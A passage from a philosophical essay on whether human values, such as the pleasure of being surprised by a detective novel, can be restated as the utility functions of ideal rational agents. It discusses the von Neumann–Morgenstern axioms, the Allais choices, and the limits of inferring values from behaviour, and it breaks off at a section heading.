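# Whether human values can be restated in the terms of perfectly rational agents

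## The question and its terms

Much of what people value seems to depend on the limits of their minds. A reader enjoys a detective novel because she cannot guess the murderer. In the last chapter she learns that the doctor did it and sees that the clues had pointed to the doctor all along. Like all humans, she is a bounded agent, meaning that her knowledge, memory, attention and reasoning are limited. Philosophers and economists often compare bounded agents with an ideal agent, an imagined one that reasons without error, forgets nothing and knows everything there is to know. The ideal agent would identify the doctor in the first chapter and have nothing left to look forward to. Can what the reader values be stated in terms that this agent would use, or would something be lost? The same question arises for discovery, courage and play, which seem to require minds that can be ignorant, afraid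 or bored. A further question is whether a world of ideal agents could be good by standards that humans cannot express.

### Why a perfect reasoner makes a poor reader

The conflict between a good mind and a good mystery is more than an impression. Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2025), in *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories with Language Models*, built a probabilistic model of the genre, which they went on to apply to machine-written stories. In their model a reader is a rule that gives each suspect a probability after every paragraph. They compare each reader with a "know-it-all", who knows exactly how likely the story is to continue in each possible way, and they measure how uninformed a reader M is by the cross-entropy

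$$H(M_\infty; M) = -\sum_{y} p_\infty(y)\,\log p_M(y)$$

where y runs over the suspects, p∞(y) is the know-it-all's probability that y did it, and p_M(y) is the reader's. A reader with no idea, who spreads her belief evenly over four suspects, scores log 4, or 2 bits. Suppose that by the penultimate chapter the know-it-all is sure of the doctor. A reader who still gives the doctor a 5 per cent chance scores about 4.3 bits, which is worse than having no opinion at all. Wagner and colleagues call a reader in this state strongly surprised.

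They then prove that no reader can be both strongly surprised and intelligent if the stories are "externally coherent". In such stories, a brilliant detective who works from the clues alone learns about as much from each clue as the know-it-all does. An intelligent reader gains nearly as much from the clues as the brilliant detective. Every reader starts with belief spread evenly over the possibilities. On average, a new clue cannot leave the know-it-all less informed, so it cannot leave the brilliant detective or the intelligent reader much less informed either. The intelligent reader's score therefore never rises far above its starting value of log 4, as it would have to for her to be strongly surprised.

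The theorem concerns averages over all the stories that a given source might produce. A faultless reasoner can still back the wrong suspect in a particular book if the evidence happens to point that way, but an author who keeps to the proviso cannot fool him systematically. Wagner and colleagues conclude that a successful mystery needs two readers, one whom the author misleads and one who follows the logic, and that a single human can be both only by changing along the way, for instance when she looks back from the last page. The novel reader's pleasure seems to consist largely in that change, which an agent that starts with the understanding she reaches at the end does not go through.

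It is less clear how much else the agent would lose. On the usual account, suspense consists of fear, hope and uncertainty about the outcome, yet people report feeling it at films they have seen many times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Suspense* reviews four explanations, including Noël Carroll's proposal that a viewer need only imagine the outcome as open. If Carroll is right, an agent that knows who the murderer is could still feel suspense by imagining that it doesn't know. One objection in the entry is that the proposal doesn't explain why repeat viewers commonly feel less suspense than they did the first time. Surprise seems harder to produce through imagination than suspense.

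### Four ways of being ideal

The word "ideal" covers four separate improvements on humans, and an argument that holds for one can fail for another. An agent has coherent preferences if its rankings are consistent, which they would not be if it preferred Christie to Doyle, Doyle to Sayers and Sayers to Christie. Its inference is faultless if it draws the conclusions that the evidence supports, each with the right degree of confidence. It has full information if it knows all the relevant facts. If it has unlimited memory and time, it can hold in mind and finish any chain of reasoning, however long.

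Coherent preferences, full information, faultless inference and unlimited time to think are separate properties, and an agent can have one without another. Dr Watson may rank his evening entertainments consistently and still always suspect the wrong man. The know-it-all reader of a detective story makes faultless inferences but lacks full information. As Wagner and colleagues point out, if chance affects how the story continues, this reader knows the exact odds of every ending but not which one will come. Someone who turns straight to the last page knows the culprit but may be unable to explain how the clues identified him. A reader with perfect recall and a century to spend on the book may keep repeating the same fallacy, while a chess player who makes no errors of deduction may still lack the time to work through every possible game. Even an agent with all the facts, unlimited time and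 no errors of inference might have circular preferences, unless circular preferences are themselves an error of reasoning, which would have to be argued for.

In the opening chapters of the mystery, most of the clues have yet to appear. In Wagner and colleagues' model, every reader, however clever, should then regard the suspects as about equally likely, so faultless inference would spoil the book only gradually. To name the doctor in the first chapter, the ideal agent would also need full information, or at least a very good knowledge of the author's habits. An agent that lacked only full information would still have some mystery to enjoy, though the author could not count on misleading it.

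### What it is to value something

A preference is a ranking of options. For example, a reader may prefer an unread Agatha Christie novel to one whose ending she knows. A value is something she considers worth wanting, usually for reasons she could give, and it underlies her ranking. Writers do not always distinguish the two. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls "human values" a notoriously imprecise term and describes a prominent approach, with roots in rational choice theory, that defines values in terms of preferences. This approach gains precision but loses information, because two people can share a ranking and differ in what they value. One reader may avoid spoilers because she loves surprise, and another because she has promised her book club not to read ahead.

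The book-club member values her ignorance instrumentally. The EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, defines instrumental value as the value a thing has through its effects on other things. Intrinsic value is the value a thing has for its own sake. To find it, one can keep asking what is good about a thing until there is no further answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this with a chain of questions that ends in something that "just is" good. Our reader might say that mysteries relax her after work. If that is her only reason, it hardly matters that the ideal agent can't be surprised, since it could relax in some other way if it needed to. The puzzle has force only if she answers that falling for the trick and then seeing the pattern is good for its own sake. The encyclopedia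 also reproduces William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, which includes both knowledge and understanding and "adventure and novelty". These goods conflict in a detective novel, because whatever the reader already knows can no longer surprise her.

The word "intrinsic" is ambiguous. G. E. Moore proposed to judge a thing's intrinsic value by imagining it in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would be good. A plot twist does badly on this test, since it is a surprise only in relation to what some reader expected. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) discusses the difference between intrinsic value in the strict sense, which depends on a thing's internal properties, and final value, which a thing has if it is valuable as an end. A twist could have final value without having intrinsic value in the strict sense, although the Stanford Encyclopedia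 of Philosophy remarks that "intrinsic" is customarily used for both. One could also apply Moore's test to the whole episode, including the reader, but then her ignorance is part of what is good, and no one can remove it and keep the rest.

### Translating behaviour, content and authority

A translation of behaviour finds a utility function that produces the same choices the reader makes. A utility function gives each outcome a number so that preferred options have higher expected numbers. If "finishes the book unspoiled" gets a 10 and "hears the ending from a friend" gets a 2, an agent that maximises the expected number will leave the room when the friend begins to talk, just as she does. A theorem of decision theory guarantees that such a function exists for anyone whose choices are orderly enough, but the numbers don't show why she leaves.

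The online essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* offers a way to make this gap precise. It models a person as a pair, a reward function R for what she wants and a planner p that turns R into behavior, and it counts the pair as compatible with her if p(R) matches what she does in all circumstances. A reader who never peeks at the last page of a murder mystery fits both the pair "wants surprise, plans well" and the pair "wants to know the murderer as soon as possible, plans terribly", so her behavior alone does not show which is right.

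A translation of content must keep the reasons too, so that the ideal agent values the same things on the same grounds. Wagner and colleagues score the surprise in a story by the average probability that a gullible reader gives to the true culprit over the course of the book, with lower scores meaning more surprise. An ideal agent could understand that formula completely without ever having been gullible. If it added the condition that the clues must fit together afterwards, it could pick out roughly the right books. It would still be some way from valuing them for the reader's reason. She wants to fall for the trick and then see through it, and does not care whether her probabilities follow a certain curve. It is an open question whether "fall for" means anything more than what the curve records to an agent that has never fallen for a trick.

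A translation of authority requires that the ideal agent's verdict give the actual person a reason to follow it. Suppose a novel reader's idealised self, who solves every mystery at a glance, tells her to give up novels and take up number theory. She may reply that the advice suits her idealised self rather than her. Ideal advisor theories, which define a person's good as what her idealised self would want for her, have to explain what is wrong with this reply. A faithful translation of content would not be enough to answer it, since an agent can understand her reasons perfectly and still set them aside. A person can also have reason to follow advice she doesn't understand. A beginner at chess has reason to play the move a master recommends even if the master's reasoning is beyond her. But chess has an independent fact about who wins, and it is not obvious that there is a comparable fact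 about how to spend an evening.

The idealised reader might instead advise someone to read the novel without asking it how the story ends. An agent that cannot be surprised can still want someone else to be. Wagner and colleagues mention children's detective stories, whose puzzles an adult can solve but a child finds hard. A parent who reads one aloud will usually keep quiet about the answer, because the parent values the child's pleasure without sharing it. Similarly, an ideal agent that could not enjoy a whodunit might still see good in whodunits. But this argument requires someone who can be surprised. In a world of only ideal agents, they could honour the value only by creating limited minds or by limiting their own.

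### Realism and subjectivism

Whether such a world would lack something good depends in part on what makes things good. Realists about value hold that some things are good whatever anyone, idealised or not, thinks of them. For a realist, the ideal agent is at most an excellent means of finding out what is valuable, and it could still miss something.

Subjectivists hold that things are valuable for a person because of her own attitudes. They have to allow for mistakes, since a reader may want a certain book only because she does not realise that she read it years ago under its American title. Many therefore adopt idealising subjectivism, which appeals to the attitudes she would have after some idealisation procedure, such as adding information or removing errors. A realist could agree with this view about every case, if perfect judges happen to value exactly the things that are good. They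 would still disagree about whether the judges' attitudes make those things good or only recognise that they are. If surprise is good independently of anyone's opinion, an idealised self who is indifferent to it has missed something. According to idealising subjectivism, surprise has value for the reader only if her idealised self wants her to have it.

Both sides also need to distinguish what is good for someone from what is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a villain's health, which is good for the villain even if one denies that his being healthy is a good thing. Similarly, surprise might be good for the reader even if more surprise would not make the world better.

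### Where the question arose

Philosophers came to this question through theories about idealised judges. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed analysing moral statements in terms of how an ideal observer would react. He described this observer as omniscient about non-moral facts, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and in other respects normal. The last condition is hard to meet, because it is not obvious that an omniscient being could be normal in other respects.

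Economists' models of rational choice require preferences to be coherent but leave open what the preferences are for. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, this tradition and statistical decision theory influenced reinforcement learning, and the preference-based approach now dominates research on making AI systems act reliably on human values.

Around 2010, contributors to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, argued over what "human values" refers to. Some doubted that anyone can separate a person's values from her errors. The LessWrong wiki entry *Complexity of value* sets out two theses from these debates. The complexity thesis is that a few simple rules cannot sum up what people care about. The fragility thesis is that losing even a small part of what people care about could lead to results that most people would find unacceptable. The entry gives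 the example of a future that keeps every human value except novelty, which might consist of individuals replaying a single optimal experience for ever. An ideal agent that could not be bored might see nothing wrong with this.

A commenter on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a related text, observed that views on the forum tended to come in pairs. People who deny realism tend to think value is complex, because value that depends on human characteristics can take its complexity from them, while realism fits well with the view that value is simple. The commenter thought forum members were overconfident in dismissing the realist pair, given what professional philosophers believe. If value takes its complexity from humans, it may also take some of its shape from their limits, and it isn't obvious that a mind without those limits would judge it better. But the novel reader's love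 of surprise may turn out to be a roundabout way to something the ideal agent already has if value is simple and independent of humans.

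## What a utility function can carry over from human choices

The standard way to describe what a perfectly rational agent wants is to write down its utility function. To restate the novel reader's love of surprise for such an agent, we could therefore start by looking for a utility function that fits her choices. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such a function exists.

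### The axioms and the theorem

Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries. Write A ≻ B if a person prefers A to B, and A ∼ B if she is indifferent between them. ApC is a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, lists four axioms that her preferences must satisfy:

- Completeness: A ≻ B, or B ≻ A, or A ∼ B. She can rank any two lotteries or call them equally good.
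- Transitivity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C. Her preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: A ≻ B if and only if ApC ≻ BpC, for any p above 0. Adding the same chance of some third thing to both sides does not change which she prefers.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, neither of them 0 or 1, such that ApC ≻ B ≻ AqC. If she prefers a good restaurant to a mediocre one, there is some risk of death so small that she would run it for the better meal.

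Her preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function u such that u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ≻ B, and

$$u(ApB) = p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(B)$$

The second condition means that the utility of a lottery is its expected utility.

Suppose the reader's best possible evening is an unspoiled mystery, her worst is hearing the ending from a friend, and rereading an old favourite comes in between. Give the best evening 1 and the worst 0. The axioms ensure that she is indifferent between rereading the old favourite and some gamble between the best and worst evenings. If that gamble has a 60 per cent chance of the best evening, rereading gets 0.6. Independence then lets one replace rereading with this gamble inside any larger lottery. Repeating such swaps reduces every lottery to a single chance of the best evening, and this chance is the lottery's expected utility. The scale is arbitrary, since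 multiplying every number by 8 and adding 2 gives 10, 2 and 6.8 but leaves her choices the same.

The 0.6 shows how much risk of a spoiler she would accept for the chance of a new mystery, but not why she dislikes spoilers. The theorem also does not prove that she calculates anything. As Carlsmith points out, defenders of the theory usually claim only that ideally rational agents act like maximisers of expected utility. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities are given, and a single choice reveals little without them. In one of his examples, a gardener gives up a walk to keep deer off her garden. She may think the deer have a 1 per cent chance of coming and the garden is worth 150 walks, or that they have a 10 per cent chance and it is worth 15.

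### Preferences that run in a circle

*consistencies as meta preferences*, an essay on an online forum about AI, describes a traveller who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. No utility function over the three cities can fit these preferences, because San Francisco's utility would have to be greater than itself. If she is willing to pay 20 dollars for a taxi to a city she prefers, three rides will bring her back to where she started with 60 dollars less. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and many think it shows that circular preferences are irrational.

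But perhaps she lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend her weekends in San Jose. Then she isn't wasting money on taxis. The mistake was to treat "being in Berkeley" as one outcome even though she distinguishes evenings there from working days. A utility function that assigns numbers to cities at particular times can represent her preferences.

It is less obvious what to do when a person's reasons depend on which options he turned down. Carlsmith discusses a man who would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because choosing Rome is cultured and so doesn't look like cowardice. Yet he would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because he dislikes holidays and wants to watch television. One can remove the circle by splitting "home" in two:

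home, having turned down Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having turned down the mountains

By transitivity he must now prefer staying at home after an offer of Rome to staying at home after an offer of the mountains, although no travel agent could offer him that choice. Carlsmith makes sense of the comparison by imagining that God, before creating anything, lets someone choose between worlds, each with its complete history. The choice is not an event in any of those worlds, so nobody can be a coward for making it. The man can then compare a world that contains the first evening at home with one that contains the second.

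Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that circular preferences do not always need to be removed, because transitivity binds a rational person only in some cases. If he is right, an agent could be perfectly rational and still have no utility function.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices that violate independence. In the usual modern version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the four lotteries pay as follows in dollars:

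| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure Million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Near-Sure Gamble | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| Eleven Tickets | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| Ten Tickets | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Many people choose the Sure Million over the Near-Sure Gamble and also choose Ten Tickets over Eleven Tickets. They don't want to risk a certain fortune, but when they will probably win nothing anyway, they go for the larger prize. If u is their utility function, preferring the Sure Million means that

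$$u(1m) > 0.89\,u(1m) + 0.10\,u(5m) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and, after subtracting 0.89u(1m) from both sides,

$$0.11\,u(1m) > 0.10\,u(5m) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

Preferring Ten Tickets to Eleven Tickets means that

$$0.10\,u(5m) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1m) + 0.89\,u(0)$$

and, after subtracting 0.89u(0),

$$0.10\,u(5m) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1m)$$

So 0.11u(1m) would have to be both greater and smaller than the same quantity. No utility function over sums of money fits both choices.

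One could conclude that these people are making a mistake, or that the theory is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* surveys rivals to expected utility that replace or extend one of its components. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, for example, a rational agent may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Suppose an agent treats a probability p of doing better as if it were p², and assigns values of 0, 1 and 2 to winning nothing, one million and five million. The Sure Million is then worth 1 and the Near-Sure Gamble 0.99, while Ten Tickets is worth 0.020 and Eleven Tickets 0.012. Out of caution, this agent chooses the Sure Million and Ten Tickets, as these people do.

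The standard repair keeps expected utility and describes the prizes more finely. Someone who draws ticket 1 in the Near-Sure Gamble does not simply end up with nothing. She ends up with nothing after refusing a sure million, and she will regret it for years. If this outcome, 0\*, has its own utility, the preference for the Sure Million requires only that

$$0.11\,u(1m) > 0.10\,u(5m) + 0.01\,u(0^*)$$

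and the contradiction disappears if u(0\*) is low enough.

How low u(0\*) must be depends on how much she values the larger prize. If her utilities for nothing, one million and five million are 0, 1 and 1.2, u(0\*) must be below −1, so regret must lower her utility by more than a million dollars would raise it. If five million is worth 1.5, u(0\*) must be below −4. In that case she would have to prefer nothing for certain to a 79 per cent chance of a million with a 21 per cent chance of 0\*. Some people who choose the Sure Million would surely reject that, so regret cannot fully explain their choice.

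### When two outcomes count as different

A critic can object that the repair is too easy, because any behaviour maximises some utility function if one may split outcomes at will. Carlsmith gives the example of a person who pays a dollar to trade an apple for an orange, another to trade the orange for a pear and a third to trade the pear for an apple. One could claim that, at the time of each trade, he preferred the fruit he received to the one he gave up. A madman who twitches could be maximising a function that gives 1 to twitching in exactly that way and 0 to everything else. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a similar point about an agent that does nothing at all. The ideal agent would learn nothing about a love of mysteries or a muscle spasm from a translation that works equally well for both.

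Carlsmith replies that the objection confuses what preferences a person or thing has, if any, with whether every set of preferences fits some utility function. Not every set does, as the travellers' circles show. Nor does the madman want above all to twitch. If God offered him one button for a world where he twitches and another for a world where he is sane and healthy, he would twitch until he hit one at random. And if the fruit trader doesn't care what time he gets his apple, he has wasted three dollars, whatever utility function someone invents for him. This reply fits the view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* attributes to most philosophers and decision theorists, that a preference is a judgement that explains choices rather than a mere disposition to choose. On that view, there is a fact about whether the trader judges that the time matters, though it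 may be hard to infer from his behaviour.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a stricter rule, under which two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that could justify preferring one to the other. The time on the clock does not justify preferring an apple to a pear, so the fruit trader's preferences are circular even if he sincerely has them. Cowardice arguably does justify preferring one evening at home to another, so the reluctant mountaineer's preferences need not be circular. A man who really does want apples more at three o'clock, for no reason, can have a utility function under Carlsmith's test but not under Broome's rule.

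Broome's rule answers the triviality objection, but it means that mathematics alone can't translate human values into a utility function. Someone has to decide which differences can justify a preference before there is a list of outcomes to assign numbers to. The Allais chooser is coherent if regret counts as such a difference and contradicts herself if it doesn't. The theorem can't settle whether regret counts, because it applies only once the outcomes are fixed. An ideal agent that thought it unreasonable to regret a good bet would treat winning nothing with regret and winning nothing without it as the same outcome, and would conclude that she had made an error.

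### An agent that feels no regret

Suppose the Allais chooser is right to care about regret. An ideal agent may never feel any, since it knew the odds and would make the same choice again. It could therefore adopt her exact utility function and still choose differently. If 0\* is bad only because of how it feels, the agent that draws ticket 1 gets plain nothing rather than 0\*. With utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2, the Near-Sure Gamble is worth 0.89 + 0.12 = 1.01 to the agent, which is more than the Sure Million, so it would take the gamble that she refuses.

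When choosing on her behalf, however, the agent would take the Sure Million, because she would be the one to feel the regret. A dentist who has never feared a drill can likewise take a patient's fear into account. The person choosing between worlds in Carlsmith's thought experiment is in the same position. Carlsmith requires the prizes to include fear, nervousness and regret, so the chooser weighs them as things that happen to a world's inhabitants. He finds independence attractive under this condition. The condition suits an agent that has to decide how much human regret matters, but it leaves open whether the agent would have anything to regret itself.

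The Allais chooser might object that refusing a sure million was foolish whether or not she regrets it, and that regret is only how she notices. An agent without regret could agree, since recognising folly doesn't require feeling bad about it. But she would still have to explain to that agent why it was foolish to take a gamble with the higher expected utility. If she answers that 0\* has a very low utility, her explanation is circular, because the folly was her reason for assigning it that utility.

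The mountaineering case raises a similar difficulty. Staying at home is cowardly only for someone who is afraid of the mountains. An agent that fears nothing could understand the phrase "home, having turned down the mountains" and still have no reason of its own to rank it last.

### Options on a par

Describing outcomes in more detail does not help with failures of completeness. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) presents the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument about a diner who has tried both apple pie and lemon sorbet and is choosing between them on taste alone.

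1. The pie is neither tastier nor less tasty than the sorbet.
2. Pie with whipped cream is tastier than plain pie.
3. Pie with whipped cream is not tastier than the sorbet.
4. If the pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, the cream would make the pie tastier than the sorbet. So they are not equally tasty.
5. The pie is therefore neither tastier than the sorbet, nor less tasty, nor equally tasty.

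Chang says that the two desserts are on a par, a fourth way of being comparable besides better, worse and equally good. Completeness rules this relation out. Assigning numbers to the desserts would misrepresent her tastes, because different numbers would imply that one dessert is better, and equal numbers would imply that adding a spoonful of cream to one would make it better than the other.

A defender of completeness has to reject step 1 or step 3. He might say that one dessert is slightly tastier but the diner can't tell which. Chang replies that the diner is the authority on what tastes good to her and has all the relevant information. This is a reasonable reply about dessert, though people do misjudge their own tastes. Broome's explanation is that it is vague which dessert is better. If Chang is right, parity doesn't come from a limit of the diner's mind, so full information would not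 remove it, and an ideal agent could also find two options on a par.

Carlsmith defends completeness with another money pump. A diner who will swap any two desserts she can't rank might exchange pie with cream for sorbet, exchange the sorbet for plain pie, and then pay a dollar to get the cream back. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites work by Elliott Thornley and by Petersen showing that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down. The diner would refuse the plain pie and keep the sorbet. Carlsmith also complains that refusing to compare is passive. In his story, God lets a dog called Fido decide between lotteries that the chooser won't rank. But according to Goodman, Chang holds that when a person's other reasons are on a par, the person can create a new reason by committing to one of the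 options. On this view, the diner can settle the choice herself by committing to sorbet.

Many theorists deny that rationality requires completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker and widely accepted requirement, that it be possible to fill the gaps in a person's preferences without breaking the other rules. A set of utility functions can then represent the diner. Some rank the sorbet above both pies and some below both, but they all rank pie with cream above plain pie. The set reproduces her choices better than a single function would, but it would be the same if the desserts were on a par, if they were impossible to compare, or if she hadn't made up her mind.

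### Thin preferences and thick values

The diner's set of functions leaves out what her hesitation consists of, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences leave out much more than this. Preference is a thin concept because it contains only the idea that one option is better than another. Most of the concepts people use when they deliberate are thick, meaning they both describe and evaluate a thing. The paper's examples include honesty, helpfulness, beauty, humour and health. People form preferences by applying such concepts, so a list of their preferences gives the results of their reasoning without the steps.

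The missing steps matter in new cases. Suppose a man often drives his elderly neighbour to the shops, and someone fits a utility function to his choices that gives a high number to every lift. Then the neighbour's doctor tells her to walk more. The function still ranks driving above walking, but the man, who wanted to be helpful, offers to walk with her. According to the paper, judging whether an act is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to achieve and then whether the act contributed to it, and a record of past lifts does not contain that procedure.

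A better utility function might assign the number to "helps the neighbour", which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows. The paper argues that concepts like helpfulness and novelty are too structured to treat as observable features of an outcome. It proposes modelling decisions in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options under each concept separately, weighs the evaluations against one another where she can, and then decides. This is a good objection to crude features, but it does not rule out a utility function over richly described outcomes. It does show that such a function would depend on the descriptions for its meaning, and that an agent would have to understand helpfulness before it could use the function.

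There is no obvious reason an ideal agent could not understand it. The agent could work out the neighbour's goals better than the man can. Despite its omniscience, it could even recognise novelty in a research paper, if novelty is judged by comparing the paper with what its field already knows. Courage and regret are harder, because the agent could apply those concepts to people and find that they never applied to itself.

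A utility function can therefore translate the behaviour of anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms, once the outcomes reflect the distinctions she cares about. A set of functions can do nearly as well for someone who finds some options on a par. Translating content depends on those distinctions, which someone has to supply in human terms before utilities can be assigned. The theorem does not translate authority. If an Allais chooser learns that her choices conflict, she can give up one of them or insist that her regret was part of the outcome, and the axioms give her no reason to favour either response.

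## Telling a person's values from a person's mistakes

An ideal agent that acts for the Allais chooser has to decide whether her regret reflects a value or a mistake, and it has to do the same for everything else she does. It should keep her values and drop her mistakes, but if it confuses the two, it will either preserve a mistake or discard something she cared about.

Some mistakes are easy to identify. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, mention energy companies that sell exactly the same product at different tariffs. Many customers don't find the cheapest one. It seems fair to call this a mistake, because people would rather pay less for the same electricity, and anyone can rank the tariffs by price. There is no such ranking for the reader of a mystery novel who fails to suspect the doctor. An ideal agent might treat her failure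 as the same kind of error of inference and correct it, but she would say she bought the book to be fooled.

### Whether values have a place of their own

In the forum debates of around 2010, one sceptic argued that there is no line to find. The argument has seven steps:

1. The only preferences that anyone can identify without ambiguity are those a person acts on, and these can differ from the ones she would state.
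2. How she acts depends on her knowledge, on the algorithms her brain applies to it, and on her environment.
3. A brain has no separate place where its values are written. Nothing in the wiring marks one part as a preference and another as a belief or a way of reasoning.
4. People have intuitions about which behaviour expresses a value and which is an error, but these intuitions follow no consistent rule.
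5. So a value consists of knowledge, algorithms and environment taken together.
6. If any of the three changes, the value is no longer the same.
7. An ideal agent reasons with different algorithms. It therefore does not have her values, even if it starts from everything she believes to be good.

The third step is easiest to see in a simple animal. Suppose a moth flies straight by keeping the moon at a constant angle. (Biologists dispute this, but the argument only requires that such a moth be possible.) Near a lamp, the same wiring makes it fly in circles. One could say that the moth believes the lamp is the moon, that it prefers to keep bright lights at that angle, or that it has only a reflex, with no beliefs or preferences. All three descriptions fit the same wiring, but the first implies that the moth is making a mistake and the second that it is getting what it wants.

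Humans can be as hard to interpret. In one possibly apocryphal story, a psychology professor paced as he lectured on conditioning, and his students agreed to look interested when he moved to the left and bored when he moved to the right. By the end of the semester he was giving whole lectures from the front left corner, and he hadn't noticed until they asked him why. Nothing in his beliefs would explain the habit, but it got him an attentive audience, so he might have had either a bias towards the left or a preference for being listened to. If he kept standing there the next semester, in front of students who knew nothing of the plan, the preference might have become a bias between semesters.

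The fourth step rests on cases such as contraception and sugar. Humans evolved to enjoy sex because it leads to children, but few people think a couple who use contraception are mistaken about what they want. This suggests that a person's values lie in what she enjoys, whatever the enjoyment evolved for. Humans also evolved to enjoy sugar, because sweet food was nourishing. By the same rule, a person's love of sugar is a value even when it ruins her health, and an agent that cured her of it would be taking away something she values. Those who call the craving an outdated heuristic instead are appealing to its evolutionary purpose, which they ignored in the case of contraception.

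One participant replied that the rule gives the right answer both times. The person's love of sugar is a genuine value, but it is a love of the taste, which a sweetener can provide almost as well. She also values her health, perhaps more. On this view, one can advise against the third doughnut without calling the craving a mistake. The sceptic answered that a whole network of other values outweighs the craving, and that people in other times and cultures have had different networks. That is true, but it shows only that people differ in what they value, not that a given person's values are indistinguishable from her errors.

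Another participant did not identify with everything his brain does, and thought of himself as a program running on hostile hardware. He said that pulling his hand off a hot stove served his purposes, but running from anything that looked vaguely like a snake was a minor annoyance. On this view, an error is anything the hardware does against the person's wishes. Someone else objected that he was the entire system, along with his smartphone and his car. The sceptic added that the impulses a person disowns may be valuable in a few rare situations. If the brain does not mark which of its parts are values, it presumably does not mark which belong to the person either.

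The sixth step is the weakest, because people can reason better without changing what they value. A shopkeeper who learns long division has changed her algorithms, but she still wants the same things from her accounts. The sceptic ended with a more moderate claim, that the more an agent and its environment differ from the human case, the more systems of value are consistent with what humans do. A mystery reader who loves surprise clearly still loves it after becoming slightly better at noticing clues. But if a reader suddenly solved every mystery at a glance, her past behaviour wouldn't show whether she had lost the surprise she loved or finally got the solutions she had always wanted.

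### What a complete record of behaviour leaves open

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a related result about inferring what someone wants from what she does. They assume that the observer already knows her policy π, which gives the action she would take in every possible situation. They model her with a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which contains all her rationality and biases and turns a reward function into a policy. The pair is compatible with her if p(R) = π.

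They then describe three pairs that are compatible with any policy whatever. Take the reader who leaves the room when a friend begins to reveal an ending:

| Planner | Reward for leaving | Reward for staying | What the pair implies about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | She always does what she least wants |
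| Indifferent: leaves whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | She wants nothing |

She leaves in all three cases. The trick in the second row also works on more believable accounts of her. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

If a person loves surprise and pursues it with ordinary human competence, her behaviour fits equally well with hating surprise and perversely seeking it out. Even an observer who knew everything she would do could not tell from that which is true. A wrong guess could also lead to bad results. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about helpers that do not know the true reward function. Whatever policy such a helper follows, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half the largest shortfall that any policy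 could have under any reward function.

Most people would dismiss the anti-rational reader as a needlessly complicated theory. But the theory is not complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program for any compatible pair, a few more instructions that apply p to R will produce the policy, so for some small number a,

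$$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + a$$

Given a program for the policy, a few more instructions will produce any of the three pairs in the table, so for some small number b,

$$K(\text{table pair}) \le K(\pi) + b \le K(p,R) + a + b$$

Suppose a and b are 100 bits each and her policy takes a million bits to describe. Each pair in the table then takes at most 1,000,100 bits, and no compatible pair can take fewer than 999,900. The true account of her could therefore be at most 200 bits shorter than any pair in the table. It could not be much shorter than its own opposite either, because adding two minus signs turns a pair into its opposite.

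Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming to prove it, that the true account will be considerably longer. It would have to include how large each of her biases is in each situation. For example, people who have just thought about an irrelevant number let it influence what they will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would also depend on who was judging her. The people Slovic and Tversky asked about the Allais choices in 1974 disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

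One could try to avoid this problem by measuring simplicity differently. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the true pair of planner and reward function is "00", but they would need to know the true pair first. One could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which rules out all three pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one can divide the possible situations into two groups and treat the person as perfectly rational in one and indifferent in the other, which splits the complexity between the planner and the reward function in any proportion.

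The theorem supports only part of what the sceptic said. It shows that behaviour and simplicity together are not enough to identify a person's values, but there could still be a fact about what those values are. If a preference is a judgement that explains a person's choices, as most philosophers think, one could look for it in her head.

### Looking inside the head

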